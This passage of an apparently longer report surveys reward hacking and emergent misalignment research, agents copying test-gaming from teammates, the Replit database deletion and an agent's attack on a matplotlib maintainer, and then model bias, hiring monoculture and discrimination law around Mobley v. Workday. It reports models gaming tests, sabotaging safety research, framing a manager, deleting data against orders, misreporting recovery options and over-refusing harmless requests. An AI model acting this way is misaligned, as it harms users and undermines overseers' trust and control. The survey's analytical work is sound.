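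Reward hacking is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In a boat-racing game, an OpenAI system once learned to collect points by going in circles without finishing the race. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nonetheless argues that large models bring "qualitatively new" risks. The argument depends largely on whether a model that learns to hack also learns worse behavior.

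### From hacked tests to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, reported that models that learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The tasks came from the company's own training and had known loopholes. To make sure the models found them, the researchers either described the loopholes in the prompt or first trained the models on made-up documents about them. In the unrelated tests, the models cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research.

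Anthropic's researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked, but the wider misconduct mostly did not develop. The result was similar to that of Betley's third comparison group. In both experiments, the model learned the same behavior however it was presented, but the behavior led to wider misconduct only when it looked like wrongdoing.

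Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at Britain's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks without the loopholes. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes when the prompt described them, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent.

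In one of their tests, the model acts as a trading assistant. It learns that the firm will expand the AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. Models that had learned to hack from documents framed the manager in 15 to 65 percent of attempts, depending on the model. But the average across all six tests was only 5.7 to 12.8 percent, so this test accounts for much of the effect. The comparison version of the worst model had also drifted towards misconduct without any hacking. The two OpenAI models never learned to hack from documents alone, and in one set of runs the larger one behaved better after training than before.

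In a second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems that had incorrect tests and hints about how to get past them. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting reduced misconduct in the models that hacked to about the level of those that never did, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it.

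Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model described hacking favorably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about its conduct are evidently a poor guide to whether that conduct will lead to wider misalignment. The study used only one model and one set of tasks.

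The three studies show that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but not that it usually does. In all three, the researchers gave the models information about the loopholes. This saves a lot of computing time, but it leaves open whether the misconduct would spread as far in a model that found the loopholes by itself.

### Cheating in teams of agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, which gives misconduct another way to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the bad test, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.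 "Cheat" here describes the code, not the agent's motive.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the study's main model, and from 9 to 86 percent in the older GPT-4.1. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat.

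The evidence supports two explanations for the copying. The label may work as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same. The record also shows agents a method that works, which could explain why copying was still as high as 68 percent. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one cheated anyway.

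The study provides weaker evidence that misconduct carries over to other tasks. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The models' weights never changed, so the agents were responding to text in their context, and the effect mostly disappeared without that text. The study also tested only programming problems.

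Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

### A deleted database and an attack on a maintainer

When a deployed agent harms real victims, usually nobody can rerun the incident to find the cause. Laboratory studies have comparison groups, which help identify causes, but their victims are invented.

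In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming software company. The agent deleted the app's live database of business contacts even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he restored them himself. NDTV reported that Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs with made-up data and reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

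People still disagree about what kind of failure this was. Lemkin described it as lying. Fortune's account leaves open whether the agent fabricated its answer about the data or simply lacked information about the recovery options, in which case the answer would be an ordinary confabulation. A Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that users may overestimate what coding agents can do. Replit's repairs also suggest a mundane explanation, that the agent had access to a live database that any sensible firm would have kept from a new human programmer. The company separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

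The software writer Vanlightly describes another case from about the same time, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

The second incident began in February 2026, when an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

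Whether a person was behind the post matters more than its content. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the account ran on OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, and was autonomous enough to respond to the rejection with the post. 404 Media was more cautious, writing of an "alleged AI agent" and pointing out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents, had clearly come from people. If somebody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool, but if the agent had only general instructions to contribute code, no person decided to attack him.

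Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* how the technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that he never wrote. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them.

Neither injury is new, since people have always lost records and suffered public insults. These accounts don't connect either incident to the laboratory results. An agent can delete a database because it misread an instruction, without having learned to cheat. The incidents do show that if someone has given a model the necessary access, its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output. Who should pay for that damage is a question for liability law.

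### Whether a biased model is already misaligned

Some researchers reject the distinction between bias and misalignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, define a misaligned system as one whose reward differs from the true welfare of the people it affects. They argue that rewards always differ somewhat from that welfare, for the same reasons that contracts never cover every eventuality. In their view, fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems", like the boat that went in circles.

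People who aren't focused on bias also hold this view. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a system that rejects too many loan applicants from minority groups as an example of a misaligned model. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the example of predictive policing, where the model's formal target is only a proxy for the real aim. *No computation without representation* (2020) describes the health-spending score as a mis-specified objective, which is how an engineer might also describe a hacked test.

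The health-spending score and the number game do match at most steps:

| Step | Health-spending score | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted | To find patients who need extra care | A correct solution |
| The proxy | Next year's medical costs | A passed test |
| Its attraction | Insurers already have the figures | A computer can check it at once |
| Where it goes wrong | Equally ill Black patients cost less | A false test can also report success |
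| What training favors | Accurate forecasts of cost | Any attempt that passes |
| Result | Good forecasts, but care for the wrong patients | Full marks without a solution |

In both cases the program scored well on the measure but did the task badly, and a better measure would help. The manufacturer's revised health score removed most of the bias. When Jose and Stastny trained models on tasks with the loopholes closed, the models did not learn to hack.

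The cases differ in the fourth row, however. The gap between cost and need existed before anyone wrote the health program, which could not change the records it learned from. The model in the number game creates the gap by editing the test. Hacks that leave the test alone, such as simply returning the expected answers, are closer to the hospital case because they exploit a weakness that was already there.

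A model can also be biased without being misaligned, at least if misalignment means pursuing something other than what developers or users intended. Geoffrey Franglen wanted his admissions program at St George's to agree with the selection panel, and it did, but the program was unlawful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield can still call it misaligned, because they count the welfare of everyone affected, including the rejected applicants. But a definition that broad covers nearly everything anyone could dislike about a program, which is the same weakness as in defining harm as any setback to interests.

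### What a scoring model cannot do

The main reply to the objection is that a scoring model doesn't carry its error into other tasks or act on its own. The second claim is weaker, because Michigan's MiDAS system showed that a score can act on its own if an institution connects it to a penalty. An agent differs mainly in the range of actions it can take. MiDAS could take only the steps its designers had planned, while Replit's agent could compose a destructive command that nobody had requested. In both cases, the people who gave the system the ability to act still made the most important decision.

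The argument that this failure is new is stronger when misconduct spreads to other tasks. A hospital program that underrates Black patients' needs will do so in every hospital that buys it, but it can't start giving bad advice about marriage, because its only output is a score.

The proxy argument also fails to explain why misconduct spreads. Training did not reward GPT-4o's hostile remarks. The researchers wanted insecure code and got it, so there was no gap between proxy and goal for the model to exploit. The experiments with inoculation prompting are stronger evidence. They left the loopholes and the hacking in place and changed only how the prompt described hacking, and in two of the three studies the wider misconduct largely disappeared. If a bad proxy were the only cause of misalignment, telling the model that the hack was acceptable should have made no difference. No comparable instruction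 about cost would have changed the bias in the health score.

The objectors are therefore right about how much of this misconduct begins. Someone picks a convenient measure, and training fits the system to that measure even where it differs from the aim. This problem is at least as old as the health score, and experience with biased systems helps in dealing with it. They are wrong, though, if they mean that nothing else happens, because in some general-purpose models, what the system learns in one task changes its conduct in others. Researchers don't yet understand this effect well and can't reliably predict it. The evidence so far comes from laboratories, but it matters for anyone who tests these models. A hospital could find the fault in its health score by checking the one thing the score was for, but someone who checked Betley's model only for the quality of its code would have missed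 its advice to hire a hitman.

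## The view that bias itself has changed

Some researchers think it is a mistake to class bias as an old harm of AI, as people usually do, because general-purpose models produce bias in forms that scoring systems never had. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* that generative models add "novel causal drivers" to well-studied harms. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) focus on the models' output. A scoring system sorts people into categories, but a generative model writes statements and explanations, which readers may treat as testimony. A language model can therefore show bias in the adjectives it uses for a person, the characters it invents or its choice between two texts, as well as in any score it gives.

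### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known experiment borrows a method from linguistics, the matched-guise test, in which people hear similar content in two dialects and judge the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran a written form of the test on 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which is African American English, a dialect with consistent rules of its own. The text paired with it began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".

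The adjectives came from a series of surveys of American stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect most closely matched what people said about African Americans in the 1930s, and were even less favorable. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

Dialect also affected simulated court decisions. When the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases for African American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7 and 22.8 percent of cases, respectively. Real courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, so these figures are evidence of a tendency, not a prediction of how many people a real system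 would wrongly convict. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

Training on human feedback seems to have hidden the prejudice without removing it. When models were asked directly about African Americans, the favorability of their descriptions, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When they described the speaker of a text in African American English, favorability rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers know about open racism and train against it, but commonly used training examples don't teach models to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

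Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models from nine developers yes-or-no questions about matched texts. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated the writers of African American English as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. That agreement is striking, even though the result rests on only 15 pairs of short introductions. Törnberg also added the dialect's features systematically, so a real applicant's writing might contain fewer of them.

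A model's answers also depend on whether it is given one text or two. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When a model rated both versions of a tweet together, the gap between its ratings of the two dialects usually grew, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for this kind of comparison. Labeling the dialect often widened the gap further. The labels named a way of writing, which may be why this result differs from that of Hofmann and colleagues, who got flattering answers when they asked models directly about African Americans as a group.

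### Stories that nobody asked to be about race

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models. The prompts covered school, work and personal relationships, and none mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Half of them set up two characters of unequal standing, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, mainly using Florida voter records, in which people report their own race.

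When the characters were equals, between 71 and 84 percent had names typical of white people, depending on the model and the subject. Other names became much more common once a story needed somebody to help. These are the counts for some common names in the school stories:

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
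| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in nearly one in five of the 75,000 stories about a star and a struggling student. In one of them, she has just moved from Mexico, and John has to tutor her in Spanish. Amari, a name used mostly by Black people, is an exception, but only because one model, PaLM 2, repeatedly gave it to star students.

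A scoring system can't do this, because it doesn't write about characters. The harm the stories do is harder to identify. Nobody loses a loan or a job, and a single story about a struggling girl called Maria is unobjectionable. The pattern is visible only across thousands of stories, and each user sees just a few. Shieh and colleagues cite psychological research on stereotype threat, in which reminders of a stereotype about one's own group impair performance, but psychologists dispute the size of that effect. The study did not test readers, so it is much better evidence of what the models wrote in 2023 than of how the stories affected anyone.

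### A preference for text written by models

Another bias has no obvious counterpart in scoring systems. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of texts about the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product, research paper or film they would recommend. The models had written advertisements from lists of a product's features, abstracts from the full text of a paper, and plot summaries from a film's title and year. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

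Model-written text might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who wrote each text. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model's text.

| Item | Writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
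| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is too large for quality to explain, unless people are poor judges of advertisements. But there were only 13 human judges, with six for each kind of item, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

A model might be favoring its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalyzing the same data. Some models write text that every judge likes, and some judges like model-written text more than others do. After adjusting for both, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models therefore seem to share a preference for model-written text. One possible reason, from earlier work that Żatuchin cites, is that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

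The preference for model-written text is a preference for its style, and it can reverse when the text is labeled with an author. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that model judges gave higher scores to texts labeled with human names than to texts labeled as a model's. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a similar split. When asked directly, models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to choose one to rely on, they tended to choose the algorithm even if the human had performed better. Models' direct answers about dialect also differ from their choices.

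### Résumés and small changes of context

Bias toward model-written text could harm people most in job applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common and had several models write their own versions. Most of the models strongly favored their own version over the human one, even after controls for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

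Studies have found opposite racial biases. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, of the University of Washington, reported that language models matching résumés to jobs favored white-associated names in 85 percent of their tests. A year later, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the reverse when they added realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of applicants. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black over white applicants and women over men. Anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests no longer did. Wilson and Caliskan studied models that turn documents into numbers for comparison, not chatbots, so the type of model may explain part of the difference.

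Törnberg found bias in both directions within one study. When short biographies differed only in a first name, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 and 7.6 percentage points respectively. The same models marked down African American English by 30.5 points. Auditors would therefore conclude that the models slightly favor Black applicants if they swapped names, but discriminate heavily against them if they swapped dialects.

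Some changes in a model's decisions don't consistently favor any group. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested models on consumer complaints to banks instead of job applications. Models were told to rewrite each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, while keeping every fact. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money. On average, the gap between groups was never more than half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system. A few rewrites did change a fact, but the inconsistency persisted when Priest excluded those that checkers had flagged.

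### Overcorrection

Törnberg attributes the results on names to developers training hardest against the bias that outsiders check most often, and overcorrecting. The best-known case of overcorrection involved Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked it for images of German soldiers from 1943, popes and America's founding fathers got people of several races. Others complained that it refused to show white people at all. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on February 22, about three weeks after launching the feature, and began to restore it that August.

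Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, gave two causes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than the company intended and refused some harmless requests. Google tuned the model to show a range of people because image models trained on pictures from the web tend to repeat stereotypes about who does which job.

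A lender that corrects its scoring model changes one decision about one population. Google's correction affected more kinds of request than anyone could have listed in advance, and it made sense for a doctor but not for a soldier in Hitler's army. Herlihy and colleagues warn that well-meant attempts to prevent some harms can cause others. In a small example from Priest, rewriting every complaint into one plain style removed about nine-tenths of the gaps by education and class in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but reversed the gaps by age and education in another system.

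### Ten employers and one model

Even a model that favors no group can do a new kind of harm if many employers use it. This algorithmic monoculture concentrates errors on the same people, even if the total number of errors doesn't rise.

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. On average, she will get two wrongful rejections, whether or not the employers share a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is one in five. If five use one such model and five use another, and the two models err independently, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 25.

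Real employers fall somewhere in between, and even a little overlap can greatly increase the number of people shut out everywhere. Suppose the ten employers all reach the same judgment of each applicant in a tenth of cases and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two employers' errors is then 0.1, and about one qualified applicant in 50 is shut out everywhere. But the same correlation can arise if applicants differ gradually in how easy they are to misjudge. If those differences follow a beta distribution, a standard model, the figure is about one in 6,000. Both figures are far above one in ten million, but they differ so much that a measured correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to work out how many people would be shut out.

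One in ten million is also too low for human employers, because their errors are not independent. In 1990, many British medical schools were less likely to admit people with non-European surnames, so an applicant who met prejudice at one could easily meet it again at the next.

The main evidence on models comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues that covers more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An employer that switches to another leading supplier may therefore gain less independence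 than it hopes.

Models that agree on exam questions may still disagree about applicants. But Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with models' ratings of résumés, and the results fit what theorists of monoculture had predicted. Models' shared tendencies to favor model-written text and penalize dialect are weaker evidence, because they show that models are biased in the same direction on average but not how often they would all reject the same person.

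Chance variation in a shared model's answers would give an applicant little protection. When Priest had GPT-4o-mini decide identical complaints a second time, 97 percent of the decisions were the same. Variation in instructions and job advertisements from one employer to another probably helps more, and rewriting her résumé for each job may also help more.

Monoculture can hurt employers too. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that firms can make worse hires overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival picks its next candidate from the same ranking the rival used, with the same mistakes, so it loses the benefit of a second opinion.

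### Old prejudices in new text

Critics of this view reply that a model trained on what people wrote will repeat what people think. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues this from the purpose of training, which is to give high probability to text that people produced. The dialect study itself provides some of the best evidence for the reply. Dan Jurafsky, one of its authors, told Stanford HAI in *Covert Racism in AI* that the models repeat "terrible stereotypes from centuries ago". Landlords discriminated against callers who sounded Black long before anyone built a language model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that people also combine polite answers with prejudiced choices, since many white Americans express positive attitudes in surveys but choose where to live in ways that maintain segregation.

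For dialect, the reply is mostly right. The injury and the prejudice are both old. The new problem is proving the prejudice, because a model can pass a test that asks about race directly and fail one that doesn't mention it. The reply also fits the stories about Maria. The stereotype of the foreigner who needs help is old, although no single novelist could have repeated it 13,580 times.

It fits the preference for model-written text less well. The people in that experiment usually chose the human advertisement, so the models probably did not learn the preference from readers like them. Laurito and colleagues leave open a partly traditional explanation. Human prose carries traces of class, education and nationality that model prose lacks, so a bias against those traces would look like a bias against people in general. They expect both biases to play some part.

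Inherited prejudice also doesn't explain results that favor the groups it usually harms. Human recruiters call back fewer applicants with minority names, so a model that only copied them would not rate those applicants as more hireable. Nor does inherited prejudice explain why Gemini depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color. Overcorrection does have a precedent. From 1981, the US employment service ranked applicants within their own ethnic group. But officials chose that formula and knew what it did, whereas Google's correction affected requests that its engineers had not considered.

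Monoculture and sensitivity to wording can cause harm without any prejudice. If ten employers use the same model, and it gives an applicant a lower score because of a phrase in her résumé, all ten may reject her, and comparing group averages would not reveal the problem.

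## Whether discrimination law covers biased AI

American discrimination law protects people only from disadvantages tied to certain traits, such as race, sex, age and disability. If ten employers share a model that rejects the same qualified applicant ten times, they may have broken no law, as long as the model's mistakes fall equally on every group. Courts developed the law's two main doctrines, disparate treatment and disparate impact, in disputes over human decisions, but neither has an exception for software.

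### What a claimant has to prove

In a disparate treatment case, the claimant has to show that an employer treated her worse because of a protected trait. Employers rarely admit this, so the Supreme Court let claimants prove it in steps in McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). A rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer turned her down and kept looking for applicants. The employer then has to give a lawful reason. To win, she has to show that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

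A disparate impact claim requires no proof of motive. The doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they had much to do with doing the jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The claimant has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can win by showing that it refused a less discriminatory alternative. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process, the claimant may challenge the process as a whole, which helps when the process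 is a model with millions of weights.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a company, and its model passes 300 from group A and 210 from group B. Group B's pass rate is 70 percent of group A's, below the 80 percent that federal guidelines set in 1978 as a rough threshold for concern. The gap is about 4.6 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and courts usually treat two or three as significant. If only 20 people from each group apply and the model passes 6 and 4, the ratio is slightly lower, at 67 percent, but chance could easily explain it. A claimant therefore needs records of many applicants, and the employer or its software supplier holds them.

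An employer whose model never receives anyone's race will usually defeat a disparate treatment claim, because nobody chose to treat applicants differently by race. But leaving race out of the inputs is no defense if the employer deliberately marks down a postcode because of the race of the people who live there. If the model instead learned to mark down that postcode from old records, the claim belongs under disparate impact. The employer can reply that the postcode predicts which workers will stay. The case may then depend on whether another model would predict about as well with a smaller gap between racial groups. This is easier to test with software than with a manager's judgment, because an expert can train the alternative and compare the two.

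An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. Title VII also bars employers from setting different cut-offs for different races on an employment test, which is one of the simplest ways to equalize a model's error rates. An employer takes less legal risk if it redesigns a model before using it, for example by dropping an input that adds little accuracy.

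### The case against Workday

In April 2024, federal officials took the position that these doctrines were enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) lists nine agencies with relevant powers and states that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" as they do to other practices. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had already told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving rejected borrowers accurate and specific reasons. Under that rule, the woman who was refused a loan because of her postcode should have been told so in her rejection letter.

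The statement gave the agencies' view, but only a court could decide whether they were right. The most closely watched test so far is Mobley v. Workday. Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley sued it in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's tools, and all of them had turned him down. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them.

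Mobley's first difficulty was that Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Federal law also covers employment agencies, but in January 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was one. She let him try again, and he argued that Workday was the employers' agent. The law firm Proskauer reports that Lin accepted this theory in July 2024, because the discrimination statutes cover employers' agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview to Workday. According to another firm, Seyfarth, Lin wrote that a spreadsheet or email program is not an agent, because employers do not delegate that responsibility to it.

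The agent theory also closes a loophole. According to Epstein Becker Green, the court asked the parties before the ruling about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who buy the tool without knowing this have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor isn't liable either, no one is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin nonetheless dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

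In May 2025, Lin allowed the case to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected that argument on March 6, 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the ruling unsurprising after decades of such cases.

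The disability claim extends the idea of a proxy to signs of illness. Jill Hughes, who joined the suit later, has asthma and has survived cancer. In March, Lin dismissed her claim because the complaint did not explain how screening software could detect either condition. Hughes amended it to allege that hiring tools can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. On June 22, 2026, Lin let the new version stand, but her ruling was narrower than some coverage suggests. Workday had argued that the amendment went beyond what she had permitted, and Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she found only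 that it did not. She did not find that the software uses these indicators.

In the same order, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law from people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools in its own hiring. She had not authorized either addition, so she did not rule on whether they were true. On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

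Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This defense answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, which by definition concerns neutral criteria. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, which does address disparate impact, but no court had decided by July whether that was true. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimants' allegations are correct and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy. Lin's rulings therefore support the view that existing law can reach a software vendor, but they aren't evidence that Workday discriminated, and they don't bind other courts.

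### Why few applicants sue

Surveys cited by Claims Journal suggest that more than 80 percent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but there have been few lawsuits over them. Experts say one reason is that many applicants don't know that software screened them, and another is that suing over new technology is complicated. Mobley guessed that software was involved because of the hour at which his rejections arrived, but an employer could hide that clue by delaying its emails until the morning. Workers also have only 180 days, or 300 in most states, to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, so an applicant who finds out a year later may be too late.

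Applicants who do sue need the data, but on May 29, 2026, Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in the Workday case, ruled that the claimants could not see the results of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because the company's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday had not waived the privilege by publicly mentioning that it does such testing. She also refused to make Workday hand over data on its customers' applicants, because it had no legal right to demand that data from the customers. When the claimants had asked the customers for the data, some had told them to get it from Workday.

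The claimants did win access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, since the company uses the same tools to hire. But figures on one firm's employees are much less useful than records of everyone the software screened.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction to keep the results privileged. This makes the best evidence of discrimination the hardest to get. The argument for privilege is that some companies would stop testing if every test could end up in court, and then nobody would find the faults. Bussing points out that testing may turn up problems, but that fixing them costs less than a lawsuit. Mobley's obstacle is proof, since Title VII would already give him a claim if he had the records and they showed a large disparity without a good business reason.

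### Three sources of bias

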